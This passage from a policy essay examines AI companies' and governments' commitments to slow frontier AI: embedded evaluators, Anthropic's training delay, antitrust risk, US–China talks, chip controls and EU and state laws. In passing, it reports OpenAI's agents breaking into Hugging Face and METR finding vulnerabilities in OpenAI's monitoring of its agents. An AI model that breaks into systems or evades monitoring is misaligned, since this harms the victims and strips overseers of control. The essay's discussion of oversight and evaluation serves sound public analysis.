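On 12 November four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the groups rely on California's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including computers. California also sued OpenAI that month. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed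 a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### What the evaluators may see

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

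The next appointment was more convincing. On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. No other evaluator has this much access. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

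On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give the terms for Apollo, which differ from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
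| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims about whether models work against their developers |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Only employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publishing | No prior approval, limited redactions | OpenAI may redact evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*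 (2026).

A more serious gap, which thezvi points out, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Rivals would need to know this to decide whether to hold back themselves. Altman promised in September to match Anthropic, and on this point he has not. Anthropic hasn't kept its promise perfectly either. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks both companies have fallen short of full employee-like access because they have trade secrets to protect.

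Evaluators nevertheless seem to have some independence, since they have produced findings unwelcome to the companies concerned. In October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

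They also depend on employees willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One added that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, such fears weaken a norm by making engineers less likely to object when it is broken.

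### Which acts cost anything

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law and described what Anthropic had done on its own. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

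Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others. It adds that Amodei called the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

The six-week delay could use up much of any lead Anthropic has. Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other or six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead and 12 to 23 percent of a lead of six to twelve months. But Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts, and that the company released two new models on 9 November, ten days before it went public.

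The same post gives a good reason to believe the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in its October filing for the share offering, and a false statement there risks legal action. METR's staff inside Anthropic could also confirm the training date, if their terms let them report it.

The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, although Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length he wants Congress to require, would total about 12 to 18 months.

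Even these totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster than the old one, using the old one for 14 days sets the company back by just over two days. If the new model makes research ten times as fast, the setback is nearly 13 days. The rule therefore delays the company little now and would delay it more if AI began to accelerate its own development sharply, which is when a limit would matter most. However, safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

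The main acts can be compared by what they cost, whether outsiders can check them and whether they depend on rivals:

| Act | Cost to the company | What outsiders can check | Dependence on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter clause | Very high if it ever applies | Little, since OpenAI judges the trigger | Applies if a careful rival is close to AGI |
| Musk's endorsement | None | Nothing to check | None |
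| OpenAI's training pauses | Weeks of some training | Little | None |
| OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 | Later access to investors' money | Everything | None |
| Anthropic's access for METR | Less control over bad news | METR's reports | None |
| OpenAI's agreements with assessors | Smaller, since OpenAI sets the scope | The assessors' reports, within limits | Followed Anthropic's pledge |
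| White House accord | Small so far | Whether each company appoints an auditor | Six companies signed together |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Part of its lead | The disclosure to investors | None |

Theory suggests that rivals in a stag hunt need promises that require sacrifice, are easy to check and are conditional on rivals' behavior. None of these acts meets all three conditions. Most of those that required sacrifice were decisions that a company made alone and could reverse alone. Google's conduct shows the weakness of this arrangement. Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan in September, yet Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei. The releases broke no promise because Google had not committed to a particular pace.

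Altman's pledge is the clearest case of one developer's action changing another's. Amodei thinks reputation among recruits can have a similar effect. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in it. This is his own account, and it concerns practices such as evaluator access, which a rival can copy without falling behind. It leaves open whether recruits could make a rival give up part of its lead.

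### Joint safety work and the law against cartels

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down on its own, and its rivals may do the same, as long as they haven't agreed to. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices or limit output, whatever the reasons for them. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

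Joint testing is relatively safe because it leaves every company free to release what it likes. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other’s AI Models* reported. Anthropic's models better resisted attempts to extract their instructions, and two of OpenAI's better resisted attempts to get around their safeguards. Sharing warnings about newly discovered vulnerabilities also raises few problems. Sharing training schedules is riskier because rivals could use them to match their speeds. But under a pact on pace, each company would need to know whether the others were complying. An outside evaluator could perhaps confirm this without sharing the schedules.

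An agreement among AI companies to limit the pace of development is much more exposed to antitrust challenges. In 1969 the US government sued American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the case was settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering. The Court held that arguments about competition harming safety should go to Congress. Courts would probably give AI companies the same answer, though the companies could argue that a shared risk of catastrophe is different from the risk of unsafe engineering.

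The September complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. As Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government should issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That work has not visibly produced a joint standard or a body to enforce one, but the plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating.

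If courts accept this reasoning, companies will have good reason to discuss restraint privately or not at all. If they do, they will lose the public signals they use to predict one another's behavior. A conditional commitment is especially risky, because "we will slow down if you do" looks like an invitation to form a cartel. The unilateral measures that Anthropic announced in November are legally safer but give it less assurance that others will follow.

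The companies may have a simple defence that they never slowed down under an agreement and that their customers kept getting better models. This defence would be embarrassing because it would confirm what critics say about the companies' pledges. The companies also have to answer the lawsuit from the nonprofits, who want a court to impose far more restraint than the consumers accuse the companies of having arranged.

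A law that set the same limit for everyone would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies would be following the law instead of an agreement among themselves. The consumers who are suing do not object to companies asking Congress for such a law, or for an exemption.

### Whether coordination protects incumbents

On the day Amodei's first essay came out, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed slowing it down.

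Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would set shared standards and speed limits under an antitrust waiver, the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports. A leading company gains if everyone slows down together, because its lead lasts longer. Fixed costs also help it. An audit that cost $50 million a year would take 0.1 percent of a company's revenue if it earned $50 billion, but 10 percent if it earned $500 million.

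Amodei's November proposals address part of this. They would apply only to frontier companies, a qualified agency would set the thresholds, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused. This would move the power to write the rules away from the laboratories, but Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries that nobody would control the officials who could shut AI systems down. On Sacks's own test, Anthropic's six-week delay counts in its favour, though it meets only a small part of the challenge.

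Who would gain from a compulsory waiting period depends on how Congress defines the models it covers. Anthropic's own version applies to models that advance the frontier. If Congress used that definition, the leader would have to wait while laggards caught up, so the rule would do little to protect incumbents. If every company had to wait whenever a model was much more capable than its own previous one, laggards would wait too and the leader's advantage would last longer. The first definition is fairer to newcomers, but it leaves the companies just behind the leader free to race.

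## What states have agreed on AI

Since 2023 governments have signed declarations, opened talks and set up testing bodies, but none of these limits how fast anyone may develop AI. Only individual governments and the European Union have imposed rules that carry penalties, and those rules apply to companies under their jurisdiction.

### Summits and safety institutes

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm. The United States and China gave up nothing by signing, but each knows that the other has publicly acknowledged the danger. Rivals in a stag hunt need this kind of shared knowledge to cooperate.

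At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on proposals for thresholds of severe risk before the Paris summit in February 2025. China did not sign. Agreed thresholds would have been valuable, since cooperation in the climate experiments collapsed when players did not know where the danger began. But the Paris summit produced none, and the United States and Britain refused to sign even its general statement. The summits' names also changed, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

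The summits' most useful product may be shared evidence. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, governments at Bletchley commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety that deliberately avoids prescribing policy. The United Nations has since appointed a scientific panel of 40 experts, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance*, and held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The United Nations (2026) describes the dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice, so it can't impose anything.

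Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes after the Bletchley summit, and in November 2024 ten members, including the EU but not China, formed a network of such institutes. Members have tested models together, and the British institute gives away its testing software, Inspect. Common methods make two governments more likely to reach the same verdict on a model, although the American institute can't stop a model's release.

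### American and Chinese talks

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

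A promise not to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons is easy to keep. A state gains little by giving a machine that decision, and it would be in danger if its rival did so. Neither state can check that the other is keeping the promise, though, because inspecting a nuclear command system would expose the system to attack.

The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, mainly because of who had staffed it, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years then passed without official talks on AI. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume them. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held the first round in September,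 while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two countries to report incidents to each other. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, so the dialogue is not limited to systems far more capable than people.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the fullest account of its contents in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, in order to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Nothing he described would oblige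 either country to test a model or withhold one that failed.

### What an incident channel can do

A Chinese scholar cited in the newsletter aisafetychina warns that governments could mistake malfunctioning AI systems for deliberate attacks. If AI agents on American servers broke into several Chinese banks, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Beijing would have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack.

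In a made-up example, Beijing at first puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 20 percent. How much it learns from the channel depends on how often Washington would call if there were a deliberate attack and how often it would call if there were not.

| Washington calls if it was an accident | Washington calls if it was an attack | Chance of an attack after a call | Chance of an attack after silence |
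|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 8% | 64% |
| 50% | 30% | 13% | 26% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, both governments know what they have to report, so a call is reassuring. In the second, they have never settled what counts as an incident, so even an innocent Washington calls only half the time, and Beijing learns much less. In the third, an attacker apologises as readily as an innocent party would, so the call is worthless. Washington would then have to offer something Beijing could check, such as server logs.

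The real channel is probably closest to the second row. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House has not defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

Better definitions would create a risk that a broken line or an official who can't be found is mistaken for a sign of guilt, since silence raises Beijing's suspicion to 64 percent in the first row. Regular test messages would help with broken lines but not with a government that chooses not to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

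An incident channel can therefore reduce the risk that one side misreads an accident, but it verifies nothing. It can't detect breakout, because a government secretly building a decisive system has no incident to report.

### An understanding that nobody wrote down

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI the same day but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

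VOA reports that the understanding on military decisions does not appear in any written statement from the talks. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and wants AI to remain under human control. The account is compatible with what Bessent described but doesn't mention military decisions.

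Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that day. In the text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised in writing to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not mention AI. The omission may be innocent, since Trump and Xi met for only an hour and Russia has no part in the AI dialogue.

Bessent also described the understanding in more than one way. In the version above, people must be involved in any military decision that AI makes, but he then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the first rule but probably not the second. "Involved" is also vague, since it covers an officer who approves a hundred machine-chosen targets an hour.

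*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster and act before its adversaries. He expects that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will rely on whatever the AI recommends.

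This promise is harder to keep than the one about nuclear weapons. In an ordinary battle, the side that stops waiting for human approval may shoot first, so each side has a reason to cheat even if it expects the other to comply. An opponent also can't tell from a missile's flight whether a person authorised the launch.

A domestic law would be some evidence of American intentions. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) mentions two Senate bills, introduced in June, that aim to preserve human judgment and accountability in military uses of AI. Congress has not passed either. Meanwhile, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command would not necessarily violate the understanding, but Chinese planners will probably pay more attention to it than to Bessent's interview.

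### Why both governments keep going

American officials say that losing the AI race would be worse than the dangers of racing. In June Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). After Shenzhen he added that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

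Trump said after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins". He would accept moderate safety rules, but not ones that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. He also called the technology "almost completely good". In the model of Roussel and colleagues, these views correspond to a very large advantage for the winner and little harm from a catastrophe, and even a joint pause is unstable under those conditions. Politicians may exaggerate before a negotiation, but Beijing has to allow for the chance that Trump and Bessent mean what they say.

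Bessent has also said he doubted there would be any AI talks with China if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to write American practices and values into the rules and then spread them to other countries. His position is nearly the opposite of the argument that rivals should agree before they know who will win. A lead may make the leader willing to negotiate, but it also gives the country that is behind good reason to wait until it can get better terms, as the Soviet Union did after 1946.

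China's government talks more about joint safety, but it also wants rapid development. In April 2025 Xi called for self-reliance in AI, and that August the State Council published "AI Plus", a plan for more than 90 percent of the economy's potential users to adopt AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Chinese scholars who favour cooperation propose modest steps. One scholar in aisafetychina considers a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and would begin with exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a common vocabulary.

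Neither government has offered to slow its laboratories if the other does the same. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has ruled out any move from dialogue towards "global governance". That position excludes a world regulator but not necessarily a treaty between two countries.

### Chip controls and what they do to cooperation

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly because it says they would strengthen the Chinese military. In November 2026 the best Nvidia chip Chinese companies could buy was the H200, which required a licence. Bessent ranked it in the second tier.

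On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using better chips through data centres abroad. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on the day the two presidents met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry also objected.

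The controls could make a later agreement easier to keep. In Gan's model, a pause fails from the start if the follower has as much computing power as the leader. A government confident of its lead might therefore be more willing to pause. But China would be agreeing to stay behind, and it has less to lose by refusing.

In the longer term, verification could also become harder as China makes more of its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were many years behind. Trump said of chip sales generally that if the United States didn't sell chips to China, China would make them itself. Most proposals for verification, including Plan A, start by counting the chips that leave a handful of known factories. The more chips China makes at home, the more inspectors would have to rely on records that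 Beijing controls.

Washington could instead offer chips in return for restraint or inspections. According to Brookings, the two governments still have to settle the link between the dialogue and the export controls. Trump has suggested that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. But he tied this to the age of the chips, and China has no reason to hold back in exchange for a concession it would get anyway.

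### Laws that make promises harder to break

A law can make a company's promise more credible in three ways. It penalizes breaking the promise. It also binds competitors, so a company that complies is less likely to fall behind. And repealing it usually takes a legislature months and happens in public, so rivals have warning. A foreign government that distrusts a company's assurances can still read the law and see whether courts enforce it.

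The EU's AI Act has set rules for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest rules apply to the most capable models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes or have a model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

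California's law on frontier developers, in force since January 2026, enforces companies' own promises. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. A company may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under such a rule, Anthropic could drop its promise to pause, as it did in February, but it could not ignore the promise while keeping it on its website.

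New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after legislators agreed to cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about ten minutes' revenue. Neither would deter a company that thought a few months' lead would decide the race. Losing the European market would hurt more, and so might an investigation that forced the company to reveal what it had done.

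There has been little enforcement so far. At the beginning of December 2026, the Commission had held its new powers for only four months. Its cases against Apple and Meta under another digital law took 13 months from opening to fine, so a first fine for an AI developer is very unlikely before the second half of 2027. New York can't enforce its law yet. California has sued OpenAI, as described above, but the case is only weeks old and there is no judgment yet.

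These laws also cover little of what rival governments fear most. The AI Act exempts military and national-security uses and mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it largely excludes models that a laboratory uses only for its own research. The American laws bind companies but not the federal government. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, making those laws less dependable as commitments.

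### Which uncertainties remain

The measures rely on different mechanisms, and each helps with only part of what rivals don't know.

| Measure | Mechanism | What it makes less uncertain | What a rival can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations and scientific reports | Shared norms | How dangerous AI is | The published evidence |
| Safety institutes' joint tests | An institution without power to enforce | How dangerous particular models are | Methods and published results |
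| Incident channel | An institution | Whether an incident was deliberate | Only what the caller sends |
| Understandings on nuclear and military decisions | Shared norms | What the other side intends | Almost nothing |
| Chip export controls | None, since one side imposes them | How much computing power China can buy | Published rules and some shipments |
| EU and state laws | Commitments backed by regulators and courts | How companies handle new models | Published frameworks, rulings and fines |

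None of these agreements gives either government information about when transformative AI will arrive or who is ahead. The planned exchange on testing could help a little if each side showed the other how its best models had scored, but Bessent has spoken only of sharing practices.

The American and Chinese arrangements also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the previous AI channel between the two countries did not last beyond the term of the president who opened it. If Hassabis is right that AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2029, the next change of president could come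 when the two governments most need to communicate.
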